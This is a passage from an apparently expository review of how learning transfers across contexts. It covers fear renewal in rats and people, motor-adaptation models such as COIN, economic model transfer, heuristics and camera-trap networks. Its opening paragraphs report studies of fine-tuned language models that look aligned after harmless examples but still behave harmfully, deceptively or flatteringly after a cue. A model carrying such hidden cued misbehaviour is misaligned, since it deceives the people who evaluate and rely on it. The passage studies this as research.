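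Most of these experiments used another language model to judge the answers. Typically, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence, and the researchers count coherent answers that score below 30 for agreement as misaligned. The reported rate therefore depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions. Researchers leave incoherent answers out of the calculation, which can distort comparisons between models. For instance, Mai and Kaczér had to exclude about 40 per cent of the answers that their model gave after a cue when it was trained without added harmless examples.

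Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate can also behave badly in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. In 68 per cent of pairs with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour, on a scale from 0 (no change from fine-tuning) to 1 (the worst possible result).

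Language models wrote much of the training data, which can introduce accidental patterns. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples made misaligned models behave well again. But the good and bad answers differed in length, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. The models had used length as a cue, so the apparent recovery did not show that they had unlearned the bad behaviour.

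The results also vary widely between models, and many come from models that are small or no longer current. The insecure code that strongly affected GPT-4o had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Domingues and colleagues found an average change of 0.565 for the most susceptible of their eight models, but only 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. Its low score may therefore reflect the method more than any resistance to learning bad behaviour, so these results do not establish that newer models are safer.

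## Experiments with people and animals

Harmless examples can make a fine-tuned language model look safe even though it still behaves harmfully after the right cue. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in animals for decades. A rat that hears a tone just before an electric shock soon becomes afraid of the tone, a process called conditioning. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, which is called extinction. The fear often returns when the rat hears the tone in a different place, which suggests that the rat had not fully unlearned the link between the tone and the shock.

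### Fear that returns in another place

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews experiments on this return of fear, known as renewal. The letters in each design's name stand for the places, usually different boxes, where conditioning, extinction and the final test happen.

| Design | Conditioning | Extinction | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Box A | Box B | Box A | Fear returns strongly |
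| ABC | Box A | Box B | Box C | Fear returns, but less strongly |
| AAB | Box A | Box A | Box B | Fear sometimes returns, but the effect is harder to detect |

Nothing bad ever happened in box C, so leaving the place where extinction happened is enough to bring back some of the fear. Longer extinction doesn't prevent this. In one experiment, rats heard 8 tones with shocks and then 84 without. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of the 84, but the fear returned when they went back to the first box. In another, fear returned as strongly after 100 tones without shocks as after 20.

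The first thing an animal learns usually carries over to a new place. Crombag and Shaham trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then stopped supplying the drugs. Rats moved to a new box for this second stage at first pressed as often as rats that stayed in the original box, and their pressing declined at the same rate. When the moved rats returned to the original box, they started pressing again, about as often as when the drugs were first withdrawn.

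The difference depends on the order of learning, not on whether the animal learned about danger or safety. If a tone first signals food in one box and then shocks in another, the animal responds to the tone as a signal for food again when it returns to the first box. Bouton suggests that animals store the second thing they learn about a signal as an exception that applies only in certain contexts. By the same pattern, a cook who learned the sea-level rule before the village rule would go back to the sea-level rule in any unfamiliar kitchen.

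Context can include more than place. Rats whose fear was extinguished while they were on a tranquilliser became afraid again without it. Extinguished responses also return after a delay, an effect called spontaneous recovery, which Bouton explains by treating time as a slowly changing context. A reminder of the extinction sessions, such as a brief cue that appeared only in them, reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal, as one would expect if the animal retains the memory of extinction but fails to retrieve it.

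Renewal also occurs in people. Mystkowski and colleagues gave students who feared spiders one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30 per cent of the distress the session had removed came back in the other place, compared with 7.5 per cent in the same place. Collins and Brandon repeatedly showed beer to social drinkers in a distinctive room until they salivated less and felt less urge to drink. In another room, 69 to 92 per cent of the lost response came back. Less came back if the drinkers recorded their urges with the same pencil and clipboard as before.

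Varied training helps here, as it does with neural networks. Extinction in three boxes reduced rats' fear in a new box more than extinction in one. But extinction in three boxes worked less well if the rats had also learned the fear in three other boxes, because the original memory then generalised more widely too.

### What role the place plays

One explanation for renewal is that box B becomes a signal of safety. If so, the box should also reduce fear of other signals, and rats should be slow to learn about new dangers there. Bouton and Swartzentruber found neither effect in 1986, though some later experiments have had different results. The usual view is that the rat uses the box to interpret the tone, but the box does not itself predict a shock. In Turney's terms, the box is a contextual feature, informative only in combination with the tone.

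A place can also come to predict danger. If a rat receives a few shocks without the tone after extinction, it fears the tone again, but mainly in the box where those shocks happened. The same shocks have much less effect on the rat's fear of a signal that has not gone through extinction, which suggests that rats rely on the place most when a signal has become ambiguous.

Gershman, Blei and Niv proposed in 2010 that animals infer hidden, or "latent", causes behind their experiences. On this account, a rat infers that one cause produced the tones with shocks and another produced the tones without. It then keeps a separate estimate of how dangerous the tone is under each cause, instead of revising a single estimate.

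A simplified calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a rat hears 8 tones with shocks in one box and then n tones without shocks in another. Perhaps the chance of a shock after a tone is the same in both boxes, or perhaps each box has its own. If every value of an unknown chance is equally likely beforehand, the probability of everything the rat has experienced is

one shared chance: 8! n! / (n + 9)!

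one chance per box: 1/9 × 1/(n + 1)

After three tones without a shock, the rat's experience is 55 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first. After 84, it is about 11 billion times as probable. More extinction therefore strengthens the case for two separate causes and gives the rat no reason to discard what it learned in the first box. This would explain why 100 tones prevented renewal no better than 20 did.

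The account also explains why first learning transfers, since a rat that has been in only one box has no evidence that boxes differ. In a third box, the rat can't tell which cause is at work, so some fear returns. But Gershman, Blei and Niv treated the place as just another cue, which fits poorly with the evidence that box B does not become a safety signal. In a later version of the theory, the learner also works out whether the place is irrelevant, determines what the tone means or has an effect of its own. That version explains the safety-signal results but wrongly predicts no fear in a third box.

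An experiment by Preston and colleagues in 1986 supports the idea that animals learn whether a signal's meaning depends on the place. One group of animals learned to tell apart two signals that kept their meanings in two places. For another group, the meanings swapped between the places. All the animals then learned about two new signals in a single place. The first group applied this new knowledge in a different place, but the second group did not.

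### The COIN model

Motor skills raise the same problem, because a person who picks up a cup has to judge its weight before feeling it. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, present a model called COIN, short for contextual inference. It has a separate memory for each context and works as follows:

1. Before a movement, the learner gives each known context a probability, based on what happened earlier and on any cue, such as the look of the cup. Some probability also goes to a context that the learner has never met.
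2. The learner averages what all the memories recommend, weighted by these probabilities, and moves accordingly.
3. After the movement, the learner revises the probabilities to take account of the result.
4. Each memory shifts towards the result, by an amount that depends on the revised probability of its context.
5. The learner opens a new memory with a probability equal to the revised probability of an unfamiliar context.

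Suppose a person has one memory for an empty mug, at 300 grams, and another for a full mug, at 600 grams. The person is 80 per cent sure that a mug is full, and so prepares to lift 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 300 = 540 grams. The mug feels like 350 grams. If sensations of weight have a standard deviation of 80 grams, and we ignore unfamiliar contexts, Bayes' rule gives a 96 per cent chance that the mug is empty.

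If a memory would move a fifth of the way to the new weight when its context was certain, the empty-mug memory rises to about 310 grams and the full-mug memory falls to about 598. If the context also stays the same from one lift to the next 90 per cent of the time, the person prepares for about 347 grams on the next lift. The figure would have been 339 grams had both memories stayed unchanged, so nearly all of the change from 540 comes from the new probabilities.

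Heald and colleagues distinguish "proper learning", a change in the memories, from "apparent learning", a change in how much each memory contributes. Someone who sees only the lifts could easily mistake one for the other.

This distinction gives a new explanation of savings, the finding that people usually adapt faster to a disturbance they have met before. In COIN, the learner already has a suitable memory and considers its context more likely, so uses it sooner. The memory itself doesn't change faster. Similarly, long practice with one force makes people slower to adapt to the opposite one, because they expect the first to continue. Heald and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to their own 40 participants, then reproduced other teams' results on both effects without further adjustment. This is better evidence for the model than fitting it to each result separately would be.

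### Bringing back a motor memory

Heald and colleagues had people hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for a target 12 centimetres away. The arm could push the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved, and people learned to push back. To measure this learning, the researchers sometimes confined the hand to a straight channel and recorded how hard the person pushed against its walls.

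Eight people made 50 reaches without a force, 125 with a force in one direction and 15 with the opposite force. The last 15 reaches brought their pushing back almost to zero. During the next 150 channel trials, they briefly pushed again as if the first force had returned. In the COIN model, this spontaneous recovery happens because people have had more experience with the first force, so that context seems likely again once the opposite force has gone.

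An older explanation, the dual-rate model, does not use contexts. It adds two memories, one that learns and forgets quickly and one that does both slowly. Fifteen reaches with the opposite force mostly change the quick memory. As that change fades, the slow memory of the first force affects the reaches again.

To tell the explanations apart, the researchers gave eight other people the same training but brought back the first force for the third and fourth trials of the final phase. The dual-rate model predicts a brief recovery, because the quick memory soon fades. COIN predicts a strong, lasting one, because two reaches are enough to identify the context. People's recovery was strong and lasted until the end of the session, as COIN predicts. COIN fitted better for six of the eight people in each group, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. The groups were small, but the two models'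 predictions were clearly different.

Another experiment tested whether people update several memories at once. Twenty-four people learned to expect one force with a target on the left and the opposite force with a target on the right. The researchers then gave them single reaches in which the target and the force sometimes conflicted, and measured the change in one memory. That memory changed most when both target and force matched its context, least when both matched the other context, and by an intermediate amount when they conflicted. Before training, the changes did not clearly differ between these conditions.

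COIN predicts this gradation, but the result doesn't quite prove that people split each update between memories. The averages cover several trials per person, so they would look much the same if people updated only one memory on each trial and sometimes chose the wrong one.

In *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023) use simulations to show how such a learner depends on its cues. When a force disappeared, a simplified version of COIN switched at once if it had reliable cues, but took several trials without them. Some simulated learners missed the change altogether when their sense of the hand's position was also noisy. The researchers argue that this explains why people switch less reliably between small disturbances, though they compare their simulations with real experiments only qualitatively.

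### Tones and lights as cues

A much simpler theory can explain some effects of context. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, from 1972, each cue has a strength V, which changes after every trial by

change in V = αβ(λ − total strength of all cues present)

Here α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the event that follows it, and λ is the maximum associative strength that event can support. If a tone and a light always appear together and are equally noticeable, each ends up with a strength of half λ. The learner adds up the cues' strengths and makes no inference about a hidden context.

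Avraham, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules*, tested this idea on reaching. A cursor on a screen moved outwards with the person's unseen hand, but its direction was fixed in advance. After one cue, say a tone, the cursor always went 15° to one side of the target. After the other, a light, it went straight to the target. People knew they couldn't steer the cursor and had instructions to ignore it, yet their hands gradually drifted the opposite way, as if to correct the error.

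The cues affected this drift. Even with the cursor hidden, the trial-to-trial change in reaching angle was about 1.1° more toward the correction after the tone than after the light. People who had noticed the pattern showed no larger effect than those who hadn't. The effect depended strongly on the cue's timing. When the cue came about a second earlier, 64 people showed no reliable effect. The effect reappeared in another 64 when the cue again came about 0.3 seconds before the movement. COIN does not predict this, because its calculation uses the cue but not its exact timing.

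In a last experiment, 22 people trained with the tone and light together. Each cue alone then had a weaker effect than the two together, as the Rescorla–Wagner model predicts. People who responded more to the tone responded less to the light (correlation −0.72). Avraham and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that the cues compete, but it may come partly from how they measured responses. Changes from one trial to the next nearly cancel out over a session, so a hand that moves further one way on tone trials has to move back on other trials.

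Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Rescorla–Wagner model can't explain savings or spontaneous recovery. They think it describes how memories change when the context is already known, and suggest combining it with a model that infers the context.

### A model without context probabilities

*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses a disturbance observer, a mechanism from control engineering that estimates a steady outside influence from the errors it causes. In the model, the observer corrects the hand while a person steers a visible cursor. A second system slowly learns from the observer and takes over when the cursor disappears or the person has to aim the hand itself at the target.

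The model produces spontaneous recovery because a short reversal doesn't erase the observer's slower learning. It can produce savings in four ways, including deliberate aiming and greater sensitivity to errors. The important factor is the task the person is doing, which the instructions or the missing cursor make obvious. No step requires the learner to calculate the probability of a context.

On this account, the reaching angle should instead change as soon as the cursor disappears, even if the disturbance is the same, because the other system is now in control. Sharma and colleagues observed such immediate drops in reaching angle in their experiments. They also cite an earlier study in which groups practised with a cursor rotated by different amounts, from 15° to 90°. When people then aimed without a cursor, the remaining error was about the same size in every group. The model explains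 this by a limit on how much the second system learns from large errors.

However, Sharma and colleagues chose the parameters by hand and did not compare their model's accuracy with COIN's. To reproduce some forms of savings, they had to add the aiming or raise the sensitivity themselves, whereas in COIN savings follow from the general rules. They simulated only 20 trials of the recovery that follows a brief return of the first disturbance, while in people it lasted for nearly 150. But they object that COIN assumes the brain receives a noisy measurement of the disturbance without explaining how, which their own model does explain.

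### Two kinds of unconscious learning

The rival models may describe different parts of the same brain. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, distinguish two kinds of unintentional learning. Implicit aiming changes where a person tries to reach, while implicit recalibration corrects how the body carries out the movement.

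The researchers isolated implicit aiming by not showing the cursor until 1.5 seconds after each reach, which almost abolishes recalibration. They isolated recalibration by using a cursor with a fixed direction, as Avraham and colleagues had, and telling participants to ignore it. In one experiment, participants experienced the same disturbance twice and had too little time to plan a deliberate correction. In another, participants took three one-minute breaks during training.

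| | Implicit aiming | Implicit recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the second time | Faster | Slower |
| Learning lost after the first break | 6.8° | About 4° |
| Learning lost after each later break | About 2° | About 4° |
| Model that predicts this pattern | COIN | Cerebellar population coding |

In COIN, a break makes the learner less sure of the context. As training continues, the learner comes to expect the disturbance, so later breaks do less harm. The cerebellar population coding model consists of groups of brain cells tuned to opposite directions and has no contexts. Some of the groups forget quickly, so every break does about the same harm. Relearning is slower because cells that became active while the first learning wore off still oppose it.

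This helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether unconscious learning shows savings. The test of the two models is incomplete, though. The cerebellar model failed to reproduce the results for implicit aiming, but Wang and colleagues could not run COIN on the recalibration task, because COIN infers a disturbance from how the cursor responds to the hand. They also left out their experiments with gradual disturbances, for which COIN wrongly predicts almost no lasting change in where people reach.

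In the experiments of Avraham and colleagues, tones and lights changed recalibration, but the effects were small and required precise timing. Recalibration therefore probably depends on context much less than aiming does, though Wang and colleagues' description of it as insensitive to context seems too strong.

The experiments also show how people deal with an error that has more than one possible cause. Two groups experienced the same gradual rotation of the cursor. The researchers described the rotation in detail to one group and told the other that people's sense of where their hand is can drift. When both groups then had to reach straight for the target, the second group missed by much more. Its members had apparently attributed more of the error to their own bodies and kept correcting for it. Part of the difference may be because only the first group had practised turning a deliberate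 correction on and off.

### Recognising contexts outside the laboratory

A person or animal can retain a suitable model but fail to use it. A better cue to when the model applies may then help more than further practice with it, as the drinkers' clipboard suggests. Even a reliable cue is not always enough, since the same tone worked at 0.3 seconds but failed at 1.3. Recognisability therefore depends on both the information available and what a particular learning system can use.

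The experiments provide less evidence about whether a learner chose well. A rat that becomes afraid again in the box where it received shocks is behaving sensibly. In a new box, the right response depends on how often such boxes are dangerous and how harmful each mistake would be, and the experimenter decides both. Patients face the same uncertainty when they encounter spiders or bars outside the therapist's office.

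Most of these tasks are also far more regular than everyday life. They use two or three contexts, and the same force or tone comes back unchanged. Outside the laboratory, several things often change together, and the learner has to work out which of them belong to the context. Bouton notes that researchers still know little about how several contextual cues combine.

Short sessions can miss slower learning too. *Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026), a review of how brains learn regularities, describes an experiment in which people saw scenes made of shapes in horizontal pairs. When new shapes replaced the old ones, the stronger learners found new horizontal pairs more easily than other arrangements, though they weren't aware of the pattern. The weaker learners at first found horizontal pairs less easily than other arrangements. After sleeping, they showed the same transfer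 as the stronger learners, which a test limited to one afternoon would have missed.

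## Comparisons of simple and flexible models across many datasets

Psychologists usually design the two or three situations in their experiments themselves. Another way to study transfer is to gather datasets that many other researchers have collected, fit a model to one dataset and test it on the rest. Comparing several kinds of model this way can show whether simple ones transfer better than flexible ones, as many economists believe.

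### Three measures of transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compare models in three ways:

- Transfer error is the average error that a model makes in a new situation after learning in a different one.
- Normalised transfer error divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieves when it learns from the new situation's own data. (The 2025 version of the paper renames this "transfer shortfall".)
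- Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the error that the same method makes when it learns from the new situation's own data.

Suppose two methods learn from one group of people and predict sums of money that another group will name.

| | Simple method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the new group after learning in the old one (transfer error) | $6 | $9 |
| Error in the new group after learning there | $5 | $4 |
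| Normalised transfer error | 6/4 = 1.5 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| Transfer deterioration | 6/5 = 1.2 | 9/4 = 2.25 |

Normalising makes groups comparable when some give more erratic answers than others. Deterioration measures how much a researcher would gain by collecting data from the new group. A model can have low deterioration and still predict badly. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always predicts $0 has a deterioration of exactly 1, however large its errors are.

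### How people value lotteries

Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to experiments in which people put a price on a lottery. Someone might say, for example, that a 50 per cent chance of $10 is worth the same as $3 for certain. The data came from 44 subject pools (groups of participants) in 14 published papers, one of which supplied 30 pools, each from a different country. The pools contained between 72 and 8,906 answers, with an average of about 2,750.

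The team compared two economic theories with two general-purpose learning methods. In cumulative prospect theory, the value of a lottery with prizes z₁ and z₂ is

w(p) v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) v(z₂)

where p is the probability of z₁, the larger prize. For gains, v(z) = z^α, so if α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Losses have their own exponent, β. The function w describes how people distort probabilities:

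w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The theory therefore has four adjustable numbers. Expected utility theory does not distort probabilities and, in this study, has only one adjustable number, which sets the curvature of v.

The general-purpose methods have no built-in assumptions about lotteries. A random forest is a set of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into small groups and predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression predicts from the answers to similar lotteries.

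When the models learned and predicted within the same pool, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The differences were small. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. The ranking changed when each model learned from one pool and predicted the answers in another. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles over all 1,892 ways of choosing the two pools.

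| Model | Transfer error, in dollars | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.6–16.4 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.5–16.0 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.7–31.4 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.8–33.6 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The flexible methods often transferred well, and the forest beat prospect theory in about 35 per cent of cases. But it rarely won by much, and sometimes its error was far larger, up to 33 times that of prospect theory.

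If a new pool comes from the same source as the 44, the error of a randomly chosen transfer to it has at least an 86 per cent chance (0.9 × 43/45) of falling within the range in the table. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) could guarantee only 81 per cent for the same ranges. Wu (2026), a member of the team, includes a newer version of the study in a dissertation, *Computational Methods in Economics*. The results within pools are the same, and Wu describes the evidence on transfer as "suggestive".

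That seems a fair description, since 30 of the 44 pools come from one paper and are hardly independent. However, the flexible methods also transferred worse when the team treated each of the 14 papers as one situation. The result also does not depend on how common each kind of pool is, since prospect theory's 95th percentile for normalised error stayed at or below the forest's however the team weighted the test pools.

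### New people and new lotteries

Overfitting does not seem to be the main reason the flexible methods transferred worse. If the main problem were that they learned quirks of one pool that don't occur in others, they should also have done worse in the 30-country study, where participants in 29 pools priced the same 28 lotteries and those in the other pool priced 24 of them. Andrews and colleagues instead found indistinguishable ranges of transfer error in that study, and only small differences on the other two measures.

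The team then treated each of 24 lotteries as a situation, combining the answers from all the countries. Each model learned from one lottery and predicted the answers to another. The theories had a larger advantage than in the main comparison. A forest that learns from a single lottery can only predict the average answer, which makes the comparison almost unfair, but the theories also predicted better when the models learned from five lotteries.

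So the theories had an advantage in extrapolating to new lotteries (covariate shift, in the terms used for the cook's eggs) but not to new people (concept shift). An invented example from the paper shows why. Two models learn from a pool where people value a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3. One always predicts the same sum, and the other is expected utility theory with v(z) = z^a.

| Test | Actual answer | Constant prediction | Expected utility, a = 0.576 |
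|---|---|---|---|
| Same lottery, different people | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| 10 per cent chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | $3 | $10.87 |

Both models fit the first pool perfectly with one adjustable number, so they are equally simple by that count, but only the second relates one lottery to another.

Prospect theory is also more flexible than you would expect of a model with four parameters. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a score for how much a model rules out, from 0 for a model that can fit any pattern to 1 for one that fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes, so an inability to fit odd patterns can't be the main reason it transfers well.

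A few narrow pools account for much of the difference. In three of the 44 pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models learned from one of these three, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when they learned from any other pool. These cases make up 7 per cent of the total, so they could by themselves make up the worst 5 per cent, which lie beyond the upper end of the forest's range. When the models learned from three pools at a time instead of one, the forest's results varied much less, but the theories still did better.

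The study's results also depend on which flexible methods it used. A forest averages answers from its training data, so it can never predict more than the highest of them. Kernel regression's predictions fall towards zero for lotteries unlike any in its training data. Both methods therefore extrapolate poorly by design, so the study is weaker evidence about flexible methods that extrapolate differently, such as neural networks.

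### Cash transfers from Mexico to Morocco

Liang writes that the lottery results agree with a study of cash-transfer policy, in which structural models gave better recommendations than black-box methods. A structural model derives people's behaviour from assumptions about what they want and can afford. But the results of that study, *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018), are more mixed than this summary suggests.

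Some governments pay families if their children attend school. Gechter and colleagues used four methods to choose which Moroccan children should be eligible, based on the results of a trial in Mexico and data on Moroccan children whose families received no payments. They then used a trial in Morocco to calculate how much each choice would have raised enrolment, after allowing for its cost.

| Method | How it works | Result |
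|---|---|---|
| Averages by age and sex | Assumes that payments have the same effect as on Mexican children of that age and sex | One of the best two |
| Random forest | Also uses schooling, literacy and details of the household | Significantly worse than the averages |
| Flexible structural model | Estimates from Moroccan data how enrolment varies with wages and income, without a fixed formula | Only slightly better than paying for every child |
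| Structural model with fixed formulas | Assumes a particular form for how families choose between school and work over time | One of the best two |

The policy based on averages would have paid for only 13 per cent of the children, mostly because nearly all the younger ones already went to school. After costs, this was 6.5 percentage points better than paying for everyone. The policy based on the forest would have paid for more children and raised enrolment by another percentage point, but the extra payments cost more than the gain was worth.

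Gechter and colleagues suspect "contextual overfitting", meaning that the forest may have found differences between children that were real in Mexico but came from how the programme worked there. Testing the forest on other Mexican children would not reveal this, just as testing on other Californians did not reveal the harm from extra columns of census data.

The flexible structural model can predict the effect of payments without data on any payments. Suppose a family has an income of $1,000, its child could earn $300 by working, and the grant for attending school is $100. The family ends up with $1,100 if the child studies and $1,300 if the child works. A family with no grant, an income of $1,100 and a child who could earn $200 has the same choice. If the two families are otherwise alike, the enrolment of children like the second predicts how the first will respond to the grant. The reasoning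 is sound under those assumptions, but Gechter and colleagues think their estimates of enrolment at each wage and income were too volatile.

The results divide more neatly by flexibility than by whether a method is a structural model or a black box. Both rigid methods beat both flexible ones, whereas one structural model did well and one badly, and simple averages with no theory of behaviour did as well as any method. Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results cover one pair of countries out of the seven settings for which the team had prepared data, so the rigid methods' advantage could be due to chance.

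### Why ignoring information can help

Rigid methods have a well-understood advantage when data are scarce. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use it to explain why people may do well with simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no model with the same inputs could predict.

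Suppose small eggs take an average of 10 minutes to become firm and large eggs take 12, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes for each size. A cook can estimate a separate average for each size, use one average for all eggs, or go halfway between the separate and shared estimates. The table gives the expected squared error, excluding the noise.

| Eggs tested of each size | Separate averages | One average | Halfway |
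|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.53 |

With four eggs of each size, the separate averages have no bias and a variance of 9/4, so their expected squared error is 2.25. A single average of all eight eggs has a variance of only 9/8, but it is off by a minute for each size, which adds 1 and brings its expected squared error to 2.125. Ignoring size is therefore slightly better with four eggs of each size, but much worse with 20.

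This argument concerns small samples from one situation. Testing more eggs at the coast reduces the variance, but all three estimates will still be too low in the mountains. The argument also fits the lottery results, where most pools were large and the flexible methods usually did better within them. It doesn't explain the theories' advantage in other pools, but extrapolation does.

### Rules that use one reason

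Gigerenzer and Brighton's main example is "take-the-best", a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks yes-or-no cues in order of reliability and decides by the first one on which the two differ. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared it on 20 data sets with multiple regression, which uses a weighted sum of all the cues. Regression was right more often on the half of each data set used for fitting (77 per cent against 75), but take-the-best was right more often on the other half (71 per cent against 68).

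*Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Özgür Şimşek, 2013) examines when a simple heuristic makes the same choices as a full weighted sum. For example, a cook might want to pick the firmer of two eggs. The cues are whether an egg boiled for a long time, whether it started at room temperature and whether it is small, and their correct weights are 4, 3 and 2. Each cue is coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, which gives eight kinds of egg and 28 pairs of different kinds.

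| Condition | Example | Weighted sums | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: one egg does at least as well on every cue and better on at least one | 110 and 100 | 7 and 4 | 19 |
| Cumulative dominance only: counting yeses from the first cue onwards, one egg is never behind and is ahead at some point | 101 and 011 | 6 and 5 | 8 |
| Neither | 100 and 011 | 4 and 5 | 1 |

A one-reason rule that checks the cues in order of weight agrees with the weighted sum on the first 27 pairs but gets the last one wrong, because the two smaller weights together outweigh the largest. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the two rules would agree on all 28 pairs, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. Such weights are called noncompensatory. Şimşek found that all three conditions were common in 51 real data sets.

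These conditions explain why a one-reason rule can ignore cues without losing much accuracy, but they don't make it better at transfer. If the correct weights are 4, 2 and 1 in one kitchen and 10, 3 and 1 in another, the one-reason rule still works in the second kitchen, but so does the weighted sum from the first. If the order of the weights changes, both rules make errors. The one-reason rule has an advantage only if the cook can learn the order of the cues more reliably than their exact weights, so any advantage again comes from lower variance.

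Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) raise a stronger objection in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*. They prove that take-the-best and a similar heuristic are equivalent to Bayesian models with infinitely strong priors. Weaker priors give models between the heuristics and ordinary regression, and in all their simulations, intermediate models did better than either extreme. The halfway estimate for the eggs shows the same effect with small samples. Giving doubtful information less weight is usually better than ignoring it, provided the learner can work out how much weight to give it.

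Czerlinski and colleagues also tested each rule on the other half of the same data set, so their results cover new cases from the same situation. A rule that performs best in such a test could still fail in a different country or year.

### Simple models with the wrong structure

The cook who judged eggs by the size of the pot used a one-reason rule, and it failed when someone chose the pots at random. A less artificial example is the "level-1" model of how people play games, which Liang describes studying with Drew Fudenberg. The model assumes that a player expects the opponent to choose each action equally often, and so picks the action with the highest average payoff.

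This model predicted people's choices very well in existing experiments. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognise games where the model would do badly, used the algorithm to design new games and asked people to play them. The model predicted their choices poorly. Its earlier success had depended partly on which games researchers had chosen to study.

In the original experiments, Fudenberg and Liang also looked at games where a machine-learning method was right and the level-1 model was wrong. People in these games seemed to avoid risk. Suppose one action pays either 10 or 0, depending on the opponent, and another always pays 4. The level-1 model predicts that a player will choose the first, which pays 5 on average, but a cautious player chooses the second. Adding risk aversion made the model as accurate as the machine-learning method. The extended model was more complicated,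 but it still predicted well in other games because it included something important that the simpler model had left out.

### Pretrained and hybrid models

A flexible model can also acquire useful structure from earlier training. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did, and it generalised to tasks with a different cover story or a modified structure. Centaur has 70 billion weights, so simplicity isn't necessary for transfer either. But the language model's original training text may have described similar experiments, which makes it hard to tell how new the tasks were.

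Another approach is to train a network first on data simulated from a structural model, which is based on economic theory, and then on real data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies this to options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The network priced options substantially better than both the structural model and purely data-driven models. The theory can be useful even if it is partly wrong, because the network can depart from it where it doesn't fit the real data.

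Simple models can also fail to transfer when the behaviour they describe depends on something they omit. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) fitted interpretable models to the choices that language models made in several versions of a decision problem, which had the same payoffs but presented them differently. Across seven standard economic problems, the fitted models predicted choices in a further version substantially less accurately than models fitted to that version directly. The language models responded to the presentation as well as the payoffs, so a model of how they respond to payoffs in one version may not hold in another.

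## Evidence from systems used in hospitals and in the field

The economists who studied lotteries could choose which groups to train their models on and which to test them on. A biologist who puts a camera in a new valley, or a hospital that buys a program to warn of infections, usually cannot make this choice. The model has already learned from whatever cases its makers could collect, and the biologist or hospital has to use it on the cases that arrive.

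### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving goes past. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other cameras.

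| What the network saw | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the part around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The two groups of sites had a similar overall mix of species, so unfamiliar animals don't explain the loss. But the mix varied from camera to camera. If one camera photographs mostly bobcats, the rocks in front of it help to predict "bobcat" there, just as the big pot helped to predict firm yolks. The rocks are then a spurious feature that doesn't help at the next site.

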